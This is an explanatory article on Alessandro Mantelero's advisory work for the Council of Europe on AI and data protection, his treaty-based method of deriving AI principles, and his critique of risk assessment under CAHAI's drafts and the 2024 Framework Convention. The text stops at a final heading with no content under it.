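# Alessandro Mantelero and the Council of Europe's regulation of artificial intelligence

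## Who is Alessandro Mantelero, and what did he do for the Council of Europe?

Alessandro Mantelero is an Italian legal scholar who works on the law of data and artificial intelligence (AI). According to CPDP's *Alessandro Mantelero*, a speaker biography from a privacy and data protection conference, he is Associate Professor of Law & Technology at the Polytechnic University of Turin. He also holds an EU-funded teaching post there, the Jean Monnet Chair in Mediterranean digital societies and law. Between 2016 and 2022 he advised the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg. He drafted its guidelines on big data and wrote the report behind its guidelines on AI and data protection. In 2020 he surveyed existing treaties for the committee studying whether the Council should have a treaty on AI. The Council adopted one in 2024.

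Mantelero's background is in private law, and he has a doctorate in civil law from the University of Turin. According to Salzburg Global's short biography, *Alessandro Mantelero*, the Council of Europe first appointed him in 2016, as an expert consultant to draft the big data guidelines.

### The Council of Europe and its instruments

The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union (EU). It has 46 member states, including every EU country as well as the United Kingdom, Turkey and Ukraine. It had 47 until it expelled Russia in March 2022, so earlier documents give that number. Six months later, Russia also ceased to be a party to the Council's central treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights (Council of Europe, *Russia ceases to be party to the European Convention on Human Rights*, 2022). The Convention protects rights such as privacy and free expression, and the European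 Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has violated them. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, makes the Council's main decisions.

A convention is a treaty that creates legal duties. Signing one mostly announces an intention to ratify it. The Law Society of Ireland's *First binding international treaty on use of AI* explains that a convention binds a country only once that country ratifies it, whereas an EU regulation applies directly in every EU state. A convention must also enter into force, which usually takes a minimum number of ratifications. Guidelines and recommendations are soft law, which BIICL's *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance* defines as norms and principles that do not bind but still influence conduct and later legislation. Ignoring a guideline does not itself breach a legal duty, although the guideline may explain how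 to fulfil a duty that a government already has under a treaty.

Jörg Polakiewicz, the Council's director of legal advice, told the AI committee in July 2020 that recommendations address only member states, while countries outside the Council can join a convention. This matters for AI because many of the companies that build it are American.

Mantelero was an appointed outside expert in all his work for the Council of Europe. The Council's committees often bring in academics in this role. They can frame the question, collect the relevant law, propose a solution and sometimes write the draft, so they have real influence over the wording. But the states' delegations vote, and a text gains official standing only when the delegations or the Committee of Ministers adopt it.

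### The guidelines on big data and on AI

Convention 108, the Council's 1981 data protection treaty, has a consultative committee made up of representatives of the countries that joined it. In January 2017 this committee adopted the guidelines on big data, the Council of Europe's *Guidelines on the protection of individuals* (2017). In a footnote on the title page, the committee credits Mantelero with the initial draft and the later versions. The footnote beside it records that, of the 50 voting members consulted in writing, Denmark, Liechtenstein and Luxembourg abstained, and Germany and Ireland objected.

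Mantelero (2017), in *Regulating Big Data*, described these as the first data protection guidelines from an international body to deal specifically with big data, meaning very large collections of data and the software that draws predictions from them. Data protection law has traditionally relied on consent, where an organisation tells people what it wants their data for and they agree or refuse. Consent works less well for big data because people cannot give informed consent to uses that nobody has yet thought of, and a prediction about a group can affect members who never agreed to anything.

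The guidelines therefore call for a risk assessment as well as consent. Before processing the data, an organisation identifies the risks to people's rights, including discrimination and social and ethical effects as well as loss of privacy. It then designs measures to reduce those risks and monitors whether the measures work. Together, the assessors should have legal, social, ethical and technical knowledge, and governments should encourage people who may be affected to take part. The organisation should publish the results, but put any legally protected secrets in a separate annex that only the supervisory authorities may see. If the assessment reveals a high impact on ethical values, the organisation can consult an independent ethics committee. In his commentary on the guidelines, *Towards a big data regulation based on social and ethical values*, Mantelero (2017) treated this widening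 of the usual data protection assessment as their key element.

Asking companies to assess ethical effects is difficult because communities disagree about ethics. The committee therefore looked for common values in international human rights charters, such as the European Convention on Human Rights. Mantelero later returned to this idea.

The guidelines' section on scope presents these measures as recommendations, although the text uses "shall" in places, for instance where organisations are to review and document their assessments. A company that skipped the assessment would depart from the guidelines but would not break any law for that reason alone.

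The same committee took up AI next. The Council commissioned a report from Mantelero, who delivered a first version in June 2018. That draft, *Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Mantelero, 2018), presented his personal viewpoint for the committee to discuss, and he planned to revise it in light of the comments. In a message about the report, Mantelero called himself the Council's rapporteur on AI and data protection. A rapporteur is someone a committee asks to study a subject and report back. The committee adopted its *Guidelines on artificial intelligence and data protection* on 25 January 2019. It published them for Data Protection Day on 28 January, according to the Council of Europe's *New Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection*.

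That November, the guidelines and the final report appeared together in a booklet, the Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* (2019). The guidelines carry the committee's name. The report, *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection: Challenges and Possible Remedies*, carries Mantelero's, with a notice that the opinions are his own and do not necessarily reflect official policy. In its catalogue entry for the booklet, *Artificial intelligence and data protection*, the Council of Europe describes the guidelines as based on his report. This is stronger evidence of his influence than any similarity in wording, though it does not show who wrote which sentence of the guidelines.

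In the report, Mantelero asked for attention to social and ethical values, assessment and management of risk, and participation by the people whom AI affects. He also argued that the Council should regulate through broad principles, which he called a principles-based approach. He thought that lawmakers cannot revise detailed provisions fast enough to keep up with technology, whereas courts and regulators can reinterpret principles, and that principles leave room for local differences.

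The 2019 guidelines supplement broad principles with some practical direction for developers. They advise developers to examine the quality and origin of their data, remove what they do not need, and consider the risk of using a model built for one purpose for another. Developers should also monitor a system for harmful effects throughout its life, which the committee called "algorithm vigilance". The guidelines also recommend that public authorities buying AI impose duties of transparency and prior assessment on suppliers. This could give the soft law some force, because a supplier that accepts such a duty in a contract has to perform it.

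Mantelero confined the report to data processing and left the particular problems of employment, the courts and crime control for separate treatment. He also accepted that AI raises questions about human rights and society that data protection alone does not cover, and those questions went to a new committee.

### The analysis for CAHAI

On 11 September 2019 the Committee of Ministers adopted terms of reference for the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), which was to find out whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. CAHAI first met that November. For its second meeting, held by videoconference on 6–8 July 2020, it had asked several independent experts for studies. Mantelero covered international legal instruments. Catelijne Muller, president of the organisation ALLAI, covered the effects of AI on human rights, and Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena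 of ETH Zurich covered ethical guidelines.

He told the delegations, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2020), that existing treaties supply suitable common ground but that he would recommend a binding instrument specific to AI, with non-binding rules for particular sectors alongside it. Not everyone at the meeting wanted binding rules. Belgium's representative saw real value in a binding framework. Japan, which took part as an observer, preferred to avoid binding rules in case they created a hostile market and left countries behind, and the United States, another observer, warned against stifling innovation. (Both later signed the treaty.)

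CAHAI "took note" of the experts' reports and asked its Policy Development Group, the working group responsible for the feasibility study, to consider them. It added that the delegations' positions should guide the group's work. Mantelero's analysis was therefore one input among several, and the governments kept control of the direction.

The analysis appeared in December 2020 in a CAHAI volume titled *Towards Regulation of AI Systems*. The Council of Europe said in its announcement, *Towards regulation of AI systems*, that the volume was meant to contribute to CAHAI's reflections and inform readers of its progress. The book is a collection of contributions with no legal force, and it also contains national perspectives from Israel, Japan and Mexico.

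### From the feasibility study to the treaty

CAHAI adopted its feasibility study at its plenary of 15–17 December 2020, the proceedings of which are in the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2021). The Council also published *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law*, a primer on the study by Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) for readers without a legal or technical background. CAHAI finished its work in late 2021 by proposing elements for a legal framework, but the states still had to negotiate a treaty.

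That task fell to a successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), which began work in 2022. The negotiations produced the Framework Convention, a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. ENSURED, a research project on global governance, studied the negotiations and found both binding commitments and trade-offs that the negotiators had accepted to reach consensus. The Council adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024 (CAIDP, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence*, 2024) and opened it for signature on 5 September at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius (Radio Moldova, *Council of Europe opens AI treaty*). Article 16 requires the parties to manage the risks and impacts of AI systems. Later in 2024, CAI adopted HUDERIA, a non-binding method for assessing those impacts.

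Mantelero does not seem to have held any formal post at the Council during this last stage. His CPDP biography, written shortly before the publication of a 2025 book, lists current work with the European Data Protection Board's expert pool, the OECD's AI expert group, INTERPOL and the United Nations Development Programme. It then lists the Council of Europe among the organisations he "has advised". Salzburg Global still calls him a rapporteur of the Council on a page marked as updated in January 2026, but the same page gives his university title as it stood in 2019, so the entry is more likely outdated than evidence of a new appointment. Neither biography mentions CAI.

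The treaty is not yet in force. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch government's register, the Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories: twenty states and the EU. Albania was the most recent to sign, on 15 June, when the Council of Europe (2026) gave the same total. Fifteen of the states are members of the Council, and the other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. No EU country, including Italy, has signed in its own name. The only ratification is the EU's, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May. No news of a second had appeared by early December.

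Each party can also choose whether to apply the treaty's principles and obligations directly to private companies or deal with those companies through other measures. Norway declared that it would apply the principles and obligations directly, Ukraine opted for other measures, and the EU will rely on its own AI Act of 2024.

According to the online encyclopaedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, five signatories must ratify the treaty before it can take effect, including at least three Council member states. The EU's ratification counts towards the five, but the EU is not a member state, so the treaty needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from Council members. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. If the last of these ratifications came in late December 2026, the treaty's obligations would not apply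 to anyone until 1 April 2027.

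## How did he derive principles for AI from existing human rights treaties?

Mantelero started from treaties that already bind governments in fields such as medicine and data protection. He picked out their main principles, reworded them for AI, and compared the fields to see what a future AI treaty could contain. He set this out in *Analysis of the International legally binding instruments* (Mantelero, 2020), a paper he wrote for CAHAI as an appointed expert, and in *Regulating AI within the Human Rights Framework* (Mantelero, 2020), a scholarly yearbook chapter.

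### Why law and not ethics

Much of the early European debate on AI was about ethics. Mantelero traces this focus to the European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU privacy authority, which thought that data protection law could not deal with every effect of the new technology. The European Commission then appointed an expert group on AI ethics, and companies wrote ethics codes and set up ethics boards.

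He thinks the ethics debate did some good, because an AI system can comply with the law and still change society in ways that people would reject. But some of the ethical principles were existing legal rights under a new name, and it was often unclear whether a principle was a moral value or an enforceable right. Ethical traditions differ, and non-Western ones had little part in the discussion. He also mentions the danger of "ethics-washing", where a company adopts principles hoping to avoid regulation.

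Human rights law has practical advantages over ethics codes. States have already agreed on its values, many sectors have detailed rules, and regional courts have interpreted them. Mantelero would therefore put law at the core of AI regulation and use ethics to complement it.

Mantelero also claims that only human rights can serve as a universal reference, which is harder to accept in full. He uses United Nations texts, but the two treaties he relies on most come from the Council of Europe, and in the CAHAI paper he calls the priority of human beings over technology "a key element of the European approach". His argument from existing rules and courts does not depend on universality and seems to me the stronger of the two.

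### Why he went field by field

Mantelero preferred to take a field that treaties already regulate and ask whether its rules still work once people use AI there. Another approach is to take each human right separately, such as privacy or free expression, and ask how AI might affect it.

Mantelero's main reason for starting from existing treaties is that lawmakers have already worked out what many rights mean in particular settings. Someone who starts from an abstract right to privacy may duplicate a data protection treaty or overlook what its drafters decided. New rules based on existing law should also fit into it more easily.

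This method can treat a right too narrowly when that right matters in every field. In February 2020 Mantelero surveyed the Council of Europe's departments about the principles that should guide AI. They mentioned non-discrimination most often (15 times), followed by diversity and inclusion (13) and privacy (11). He warned that the open-ended questions and overlapping categories limited what the counts could show. The chapter nevertheless gives non-discrimination its own heading only under health, where the new rule concerns predictions about a person's future health. It covers bias in other settings mainly under data quality.

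### The four steps

Mantelero starts by mapping each field. He lists the binding treaties and the non-binding texts that explain how to apply them, and looks for gaps. For data protection, the main treaty is Convention 108+, the 2018 update of Convention 108. In the chapter, he adds seven non-binding documents, including the Council's 2017 and 2019 guidelines and a recommendation on AI from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

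He then identifies the key principles behind the individual provisions. He calls this deductive, although deriving general principles from particular rules is closer to induction. The method also requires considerable judgement, because he selects the provisions "most pertinent to AI issues" without explaining how he decides which are pertinent. From largely the same documents, he produced 17 data protection principles for CAHAI but nine headings in the chapter. The shorter list has no separate entry for the freedom to choose an alternative to AI, or for the right to object to systems that influence people's opinions.

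Contextualisation, the third step, means keeping a principle but rethinking how to apply it. Freedom of choice is still valuable, for example, but it is hard to exercise when nobody can explain how a system reaches its results. Mantelero considers this step crucial. A code that only lists "transparency" does not specify who must disclose what, and to whom.

In the last step, harmonisation, he compares the fields, puts the principles they share into a common core, and leaves the rest to rules for each sector. He counts only three stages in the CAHAI paper because he treats mapping and identification as one.

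### What data protection and medicine contribute

The data protection principles in the chapter mostly concern people's control over technology and the safeguards that make control possible. Human control must be "meaningful", a word he borrows from the debate on autonomous weapons, so that people do more than approve automated decisions. Individuals should not face a significant decision based solely on automated processing without anyone considering their views. Officials and others who receive an AI recommendation should be free to reject it. The public, including minorities, should also have a say in how AI develops.

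Transparency, accountability, good data and precaution support this control. Mantelero separates precaution from ordinary risk management. He recommends that developers assess and reduce the risk when they can estimate the probability of a harm, and take a precautionary approach when they cannot. He does not specify whether that approach means testing more, delaying the project or abandoning it.

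Algorithm vigilance, a principle carried over from the 2019 guidelines, is modelled on the monitoring of medicines for side effects after they go on sale. The chapter proposes that supervisory authorities as well as developers watch for unexpected harm. More general principles cover digital literacy, professional training and the exchange of data between AI systems.

For medicine his main source is the Oviedo Convention, the Council's 1997 treaty on human rights and biomedicine. He supplements it with other texts, including UNESCO's declaration on bioethics. Together they give nine areas:

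- **Primacy of the human being:** efficiency cannot override people's interests and welfare.
- **Equitable access:** governments should spread the benefits of AI and reduce the digital divide.
- **Acceptability:** systems should respect medical ethics and local culture.
- **Beneficence:** the person's best interest should guide the use of AI where informed consent is not enough.
- **Private life and information:** patients have a right to know about their health, and normally a right not to know.
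- **Professional standards:** each profession involved in AI development should meet its own obligations.
- **Non-discrimination:** nobody should suffer discrimination because of a prediction about their health.
- **Role of experts:** independent committees from several disciplines should help assess AI, as ethics committees do in medicine.
- **Public debate:** society should discuss the fundamental questions before applying the technology.

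Most of these principles transfer easily to AI, but beneficence does not. Mantelero bases it partly on Article 6 of the Oviedo Convention, which protects people who lack the capacity to consent. A patient whose doctor uses an opaque AI system usually has that capacity and lacks only an explanation. Letting someone else judge the patient's best interest could weaken the autonomy that Mantelero wants to protect.

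He also found four problems that existing health law solves only in part. Diagnostic systems may learn from biased or unsuitable data, such as hospital records created for billing. Consent is already weak for big data and works no better when patients cannot understand the system. Newer forms, such as consent to a whole area of research, help only a little. Reliance on AI could erode doctors' skills and their relationship with patients. Finally, EU law sorts medical devices into risk classes, with stricter checks for higher classes, but AI has so many uses that similar classes would be hard to draw up.

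### One right through every step

Article 9 of Convention 108+ gives people the right to ask for the reasoning behind data processing when its results are applied to them. For example, a loan applicant scored by a bank's software could ask for the reasoning behind the score. Mapping includes this right and the non-binding 2019 guidelines that adapt it to AI.

The principle behind it is transparency and intelligibility. People cannot keep any control over their information unless they understand how others use it. For example, a loan applicant who does not know why the bank refused can hardly dispute the decision.

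Mantelero draws much of the contextualisation from the 2019 guidelines. According to the text he reproduces in an annex, people should know when they are interacting with AI and have a right to information about the reasoning a system applies to them, including its consequences. He turns this into a proposed legal rule that every individual must be able to obtain, on request, the reasoning underlying an AI-based decision process when its results apply to them.

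Mantelero's rule concerns decisions, whereas the right in the treaty concerns data processing. His rule also covers "every individual", while the guidelines refer to data subjects, the people whose personal data an organisation processes. The wider wording could help someone whom a system judges from statistics about a neighbourhood, since Mantelero wants to extend several of the principles to non-personal data.

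Harmonisation then pairs the principle with the patient's right to information, so some form of the principle belongs in the common core. The details still differ by field. A patient may prefer not to know a result. According to the CAHAI paper, judges should disclose which decisions depend on AI and how they used its output. In crime prevention, full disclosure could defeat the system's purpose, so independent audits would take the place of disclosure.

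The rule does not specify how much explanation is enough. Mantelero accepts in the chapter that complex and changing models make transparency difficult. He also notes that explaining a decision to one person does not address effects on a whole group.

### Democracy and justice

The chapter covers only data protection and health. The CAHAI paper adds democracy and justice, where Mantelero could not rely on a dedicated treaty like the Oviedo Convention. He worked instead from broad instruments such as the European Convention on Human Rights, and from the Council's recommendations on subjects such as electronic democracy. This approach produced fewer detailed rules.

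On democracy, he says public authorities should first ask whether a problem needs an AI solution. Transparency here protects the democratic process as well as the individual. For elections, he takes the principle that public authorities must not interfere with the media to influence the result, and extends it to AI systems that spread false or misleading information.

He would limit AI decision-making in the justice system to routine cases that depend on facts. A government that chose the courts' software could indirectly influence judges, and a party to a case could not properly challenge a secret algorithm. Human oversight might not help much, since judges may find it easier to accept the machine's answer. Because of the presumption of innocence, he had even stronger doubts about software that predicts which individuals will commit crimes.

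He found few principles common to all four fields: the primacy of the human being, self-determination, non-discrimination and human oversight. He concluded that only partial harmonisation was possible. The binding instrument he recommended to CAHAI would therefore contain both general and sector-specific provisions.

### Did the Council follow this path?

In 2022 Mantelero wrote that both the Council of Europe and the EU had given up on setting common principles and preferred a narrower approach centred on preventing risk. He was judging unfinished proposals, but even then his claim was too strong for the Council. *The Council of Europe's Feasibility Study on AI*, a commentary, records that the Council's committee CAHAI had included general principles for a possible instrument in its 2020 study. Mantelero acknowledged that both bodies' proposals partly reflected several of the principles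 he had in mind.

The adopted treaty contradicts him more clearly. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the Committee of Ministers instructed CAI to draft a treaty that included "general common principles". Articles 7 to 13 contain these principles, and Articles 19 and 20 add public consultation and digital skills. The table compares these provisions, as printed in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), with the principles from his two works.

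| Mantelero's principles | Framework Convention | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Primacy of the human being | Article 7: human dignity and individual autonomy | Close match, but no rule that human welfare comes before efficiency |
| Transparency, including reasons for decisions | Article 8: adequate transparency, suited to context and risk | Weaker: no individual right to reasons |
| Human control and oversight | Article 8: adequate oversight | Weaker: no requirement that a human carry it out |
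| Accountability | Article 9: accountability and responsibility for adverse impacts | Match |
| Non-discrimination and equitable access | Article 10: equality, and measures to overcome inequalities | Broader on discrimination; access to AI's benefits is missing |
| Data protection, minimisation and quality | Articles 11 and 12: privacy, personal data and reliability | Match on data protection; weaker on quality; minimisation is missing |
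| Precaution | Article 13: supervised environments for testing AI | Missing: Article 13 has a different purpose, safe innovation |
| Participation and public debate | Article 19: public discussion and consultation | Weaker: states "seek to ensure" it, "as appropriate" |
| Digital literacy and training | Article 20: digital literacy and skills, including for risk experts | Match |
| Expert committees, beneficence, acceptability | No equivalent in these articles | Missing |

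Some of the missing detail appears elsewhere. In the Explanatory Report, the Council of Europe encourages states to provide for human oversight. Article 16, on risk management, requires monitoring, which is close to algorithm vigilance. Article 14 requires states to take measures to ensure that people affected by an AI decision get enough information to contest it. This preserves much of the purpose of the right to reasons. But states need only pass the information on to those people "where appropriate and applicable", and the Explanatory Report allows for technical limits and trade secrets.

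Article 19 is the part of the treaty closest in wording to the CAHAI paper. In that paper, Mantelero adapted Article 28 of the Oviedo Convention, on public debate about biomedicine, and called for discussion of AI's social, economic, ethical and legal implications. Article 19 lists the same four kinds of implications and adds environmental ones. This suggests that biomedicine was a useful source of principles for AI, though the negotiators could have taken the wording directly from the Oviedo Convention.

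So the Council adopted common principles, but not the detailed sectoral provisions he also wanted. The drafters kept the principles general so that countries could apply them flexibly. The AI documents they list as having taken into account come mostly from the preceding five years, from bodies such as the OECD, UNESCO and the G7, which is quite different from extracting principles treaty by treaty.

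Negotiation probably explains part of the difference, because a scholar working alone can write a precise rule more easily than dozens of governments can agree on one. Eleven states from outside the Council took part, and each already had its own human rights law. Stoyanova (2025) argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the treaty must be understood in the context of its negotiation, which affected how it covers public and private uses of AI.

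### How far the method can go

Mantelero's conclusions in the chapter are provisional, though he thinks the results appear to validate the method. Two fields are a weak test, and these two were likely to share some common ground from the start. He chose them partly because they overlap, since many AI systems use health data and both fields treat self-determination as central. The CAHAI paper is a harder test, and in it the common core shrank to a handful of principles.

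The age of the treaties is a further difficulty. Mantelero knew they were not written with AI in mind, so he used newer non-binding texts to contextualise them. But much of his derivation depends on those texts. In the CAHAI paper, he cites the 2019 guidelines for 14 of the 17 data protection principles and Convention 108+ itself for only three. The chapter cites the treaty more often, for instance on accountability and data minimisation. Still, the guidelines were based on his own earlier report, so they do not independently support his principles.

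Newer texts also become outdated. Neither of his lists of principles, for data protection and for health, covers identifying AI-generated content, which the negotiators put into Article 8. In the CAHAI paper he also argued that machine learning could find patterns in legal data but could not perform legal reasoning. That claim was about the technology of 2020 and is a poor basis for a lasting rule, but his concerns about judicial independence and secret algorithms do not depend on it.

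Mantelero criticised general lists of principles as vague. Contextualisation was meant to fix this, but it does so only in places. The right to obtain the reasoning behind a decision is fairly concrete, because a court can check whether a person who asked for the reasoning received an answer. It is much harder to tell when a developer has breached the principle that AI must "serve mankind", or when human control stops being "meaningful". A regulator would still have to supply most of the content of such rules.

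## What does he think of the Council's approach to AI risk, from the CAHAI drafts to the treaty?

Mantelero agreed with the Council of Europe that AI regulation should deal with risks to human rights. His main objection, made in 2022 while the proposals were unfinished, was that CAHAI had listed factors to consider without explaining how to turn them into a level of risk. His much shorter 2024 comments on the finished treaty concern its wording and its attention to context.

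### What CAHAI proposed

In its 2020 feasibility study, CAHAI named four factors for judging the harm an AI system might do to human rights, democracy or the rule of law: the extent of the harm, its likelihood, its scale (including how widely it spreads and how long it lasts), and whether it is reversible.

CAHAI then divided the work among three groups. One consulted outside organisations, which saw impact assessment as the most important mechanism in the planned framework. The Policy Development Group worked on the assessment model, HUDERIA, while the Legal Frameworks Group drafted proposals for binding rules.

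The legal group based its criteria on likelihood and severity, as risk assessments usually do. To judge severity, an assessor would look at the gravity of the harm, how many people it affected and who they were, its geographical reach, and the chance of reversing it. The assessor would also consider whether harms accumulated or worsened existing discrimination, what the system was for, and how far people depended on its decisions. The risk would then be rated as none, low, medium, high or extreme. The draft allowed for precaution where nobody could assess a possible harm.

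CAHAI adopted its final recommendations in December 2021, and the Council of Europe published them as *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022). CAHAI dropped the five levels and gave "low", "high" and "unacceptable" as examples of risk classes. It recommended an initial review of every AI system, followed by a full assessment only where there were clear and objective signs of relevant risks. It also recommended that the worse the likely impact, the more the assessors should involve outsiders, especially people the system might harm.

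CAHAI also wanted the treaty to allow bans on uses that pose an unacceptable risk, if no other equally effective measure was available. It drew attention to social scoring that determines access to essential services, and to some systems that identify or categorise people from biometric data.

### Mantelero's verdict in 2022

Mantelero thought the Council's focus on risk was "crucial". He saw more emphasis on human rights in its approach than in the EU's, which he linked to product safety and the internal market. He also noted that the CAHAI documents did not limit assessment to particular uses of AI or to systems already classed as high-risk. That description fits the initial review in CAHAI's final paper better than the full assessment, which many systems would never undergo.

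Mantelero objected on practical grounds that the Council and the European Commission both named variables for an assessor to consider, but neither specified a method for deciding how high the risk was.

Suppose a city uses AI to select benefit claims for investigation. A fault could stop payments to thousands of families, but officials could restore the money within weeks. A fault in an immigration system might affect only a few people, but they could be deported to a country where they are in danger. An assessor following CAHAI's criteria would consider both scale and reversibility, but would not know how much weight to give each, or where medium risk ends and high risk begins. Two competent assessors could therefore reach different results, and a regulator would struggle to show that either was wrong.

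The objection is fair, but it partly reflects when Mantelero wrote. CAHAI had always meant to put the detailed model in a separate, non-binding document, which its working group had not yet finished. He took the slow progress as a sign that the model was hard to put into practice, partly because it had to cover democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights.

### His alternative, HRESIA

Mantelero's own model, the Human Rights, Ethical and Social Impact Assessment (HRESIA), has two parts. The first is a human rights impact assessment adapted to the particular AI system. In the second, a committee of experts considers social and ethical effects, such as whether a lawful system fits the values of the community where it will be used. The people affected also take part.

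Because the parts are separate, disagreement about social values need not delay the assessment of legal rights. An organisation can also scale the work to the project. A low-risk system would need little work, and an internal adviser could handle the social questions, while a large project might need a full committee. The developer would assess the product, and each organisation using it would then assess its own use.

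Mantelero argued that HRESIA, unlike the two European proposals, also includes a method for setting the level of risk. He was comparing his own completed model with other people's unfinished drafts, so his assessment is not independent.

### A general duty or a closed list?

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act listed high-risk uses in eight areas, in addition to AI in products already covered by safety law. Most of the obligations applied only to high-risk systems. Mantelero preferred a general duty to assess AI.

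A list of dangerous uses will probably always lag behind the technology, since lawmakers add a use only after they have recognised the danger. It also creates a sharp boundary, which gives companies a reason to argue that their system falls just outside it. The same system may also be dangerous in one setting and fairly harmless in another. Mantelero gave the example of a platform for public participation in democracy. The organisation running it could choose settings that exclude some groups, and the company that built it could not foresee all the ways this might happen.

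He also objected to a single overall score for a system that affects several rights in different ways. A serious threat to privacy does not become smaller because the effect on free expression is slight. He proposed treating the whole application as high-risk if the risk to any one right is high.

Mantelero still suggested a list, but an open one, of uses that the law would presume to be high-risk, similar to the list in the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. This seems a sensible compromise. Both his model and the European proposals relied largely on self-assessment, so under a general duty, a company that would dispute its place on a list could also rate its own risk as low, whereas a list at least gives the regulator something definite to check.

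### The disputes inside CAHAI

Mantelero and Francesca Fanucci examined the politics of the drafting in *The International Debate on AI Regulation and Human Rights* (2023). They found that approaches differed on national security, technology with both civilian and military uses, the public sector and liability. The scope of the rules and the role of future supervisory authorities were also difficult issues.

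CAHAI's final paper, from the end of 2021, addressed some of these issues. It recommended that the treaty cover both public and private organisations. Defence was outside the Council's remit under its founding statute, but CAHAI left open whether the treaty could cover national security and dual-use technology. It also wanted to look further into civil liability.

Mantelero and Fanucci feared that the initial high hopes would give way to a general risk-based approach and a "minimalist regulation" that served industry more than human rights. They argued that human rights rules shape innovation without stifling it, and that civil society and marginalised groups needed a meaningful role in the debate.

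Their fear proved partly right. Under the adopted treaty, a state need not apply the rules to activities that protect its national security interests, although other international law still binds it. A state must address risks from private companies, but the Council of Europe accepts in its Explanatory Report that voluntary measures may be enough. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) expects the treaty's treatment of national security and private companies to limit its effectiveness. Still, the treaty includes general principles, so it is not the purely risk-based text they feared.

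The evidence on civil society's involvement is mixed. According to the Explanatory Report, 68 representatives of civil society and industry took part in CAI as observers. But Stoyanova points out that the drafting group met in private and that the public records don't show what each government wanted. Observers could comment on the published drafts without being present when the states settled the wording.

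### What Article 16 requires

Article 16 is the treaty's main provision on risk. Its first paragraph requires each party to "adopt or maintain" measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems by considering their actual and potential impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The duty falls on the state, so a company has to act only if national law or another national measure requires it. The word "maintain" allows a government to rely on laws it already has.

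The second paragraph describes these measures. They must:

- take account of the system's context and intended use;
- take account of the severity and probability of potential impacts;
- consider the views of relevant stakeholders, especially people whose rights are at stake, where appropriate;
- apply repeatedly throughout the life of the system;
- include monitoring for risks and adverse impacts;
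- include a record of the risks, the impacts and the approach to managing them;
- require testing before first use and after significant changes, where appropriate.

The Explanatory Report adds duration and reversibility to severity and probability. It also describes the initial assessment as only a first step, because the system and its surroundings may change. For example, a hospital might introduce a diagnostic system for one group of patients and later extend it to another. The original assessment would not show whether the system was safe for the new group.

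The third paragraph requires states to have measures that adequately address adverse impacts. The fourth requires each state to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or some other measure against uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A state could make this assessment carefully, ban nothing and still comply with the paragraph. The article does not mention the two kinds of system that CAHAI singled out.

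States also have a wide choice of method. According to the Explanatory Report, a government may sort AI uses into risk classes by regulation, require organisations to assess their own systems, or do both. It may limit these assessments to predefined categories of AI. A state could therefore comply by using the kind of closed list that Mantelero opposes, or by imposing the general duty he prefers.

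His 2022 objection still applies to Article 16 on its own. The Council wanted a methodology with "concrete and objective criteria", but the article names the criteria without explaining how to combine them. It also omits the legal group's provision for precaution.

### His comments on the treaty

Mantelero (2024) commented on Article 16 of the treaty in two footnotes to *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*. The paper is about EU law, and he used the treaty to support points about assessment in general.

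Some specialists separate risk assessment, which estimates what might go wrong, from impact assessment, which studies a project's effects. In a footnote, Mantelero wrote that he found no such distinction in EU digital law and that the treaty also pairs "risk" with "impact". He called the pairing a hendiadys, meaning two words that express one idea.

Stoyanova is more critical of the same wording in Article 16, which she thinks is unclear because it switches between risks, adverse impacts, and actual and potential impacts without explaining how they relate. Mantelero's reading would remove some of the confusion, and it suits an assessment carried out before anyone uses the system. It works less well once harm has occurred, because a person who has already lost a benefit needs a remedy, not just a better estimate of the risk.

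In the other footnote, Mantelero criticised Article 9 of the AI Act, which governs risk management by providers of high-risk systems, for concentrating on the product. The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by supplying technical information. He contrasted this focus with the treaty's explicit reference to "the context and intended use" of AI.

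He gave two examples of why context matters. Officials may use the same decision-support system in ordinary conditions and in a humanitarian emergency, where stress can worsen the data, their interaction with the system, and bias. A medical screening system may work correctly but produce more false results because a clinic's diagnostic equipment is poor. In such cases, changing the conditions of use may reduce the risk more than redesigning the software.

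This praise is for one clause of Article 16, not the whole treaty. The clause only requires states to take "due account" of context, so its effect will depend on what they ask organisations to do.

Mantelero's 2024 article also contains an argument about the AI Act that matters for the treaty. The Act lets a provider judge the remaining risk "acceptable", an idea from product safety. He argued that a high risk to fundamental rights cannot be acceptable merely because the technology brings benefits. The law may still limit a right where this is necessary and proportionate, which is a stricter test than weighing harms against benefits.

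CAHAI had taken a similar position in 2021. Its proposed HUDERIA was not designed to balance negative impacts against positive ones, and CAHAI left any legitimate reasons for using a harmful system to be considered at a later stage. In the treaty's Explanatory Report, however, the Council of Europe allows assessments to take account of "projected benefits for society as a whole", where appropriate. States must still respect their existing human rights obligations, but they can consider benefits earlier than CAHAI intended.

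Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, again criticised regulating mainly through risk without clear guiding principles. He compared AI law with early industrial and internet law, in which legislators tolerated some harm to encourage investment and tightened the rules once the technology matured. The chapter is about the EU, and he consulted its online sources before September 2023, so it should not be read as a judgement on the finished treaty.

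### Did negotiation weaken the treaty?

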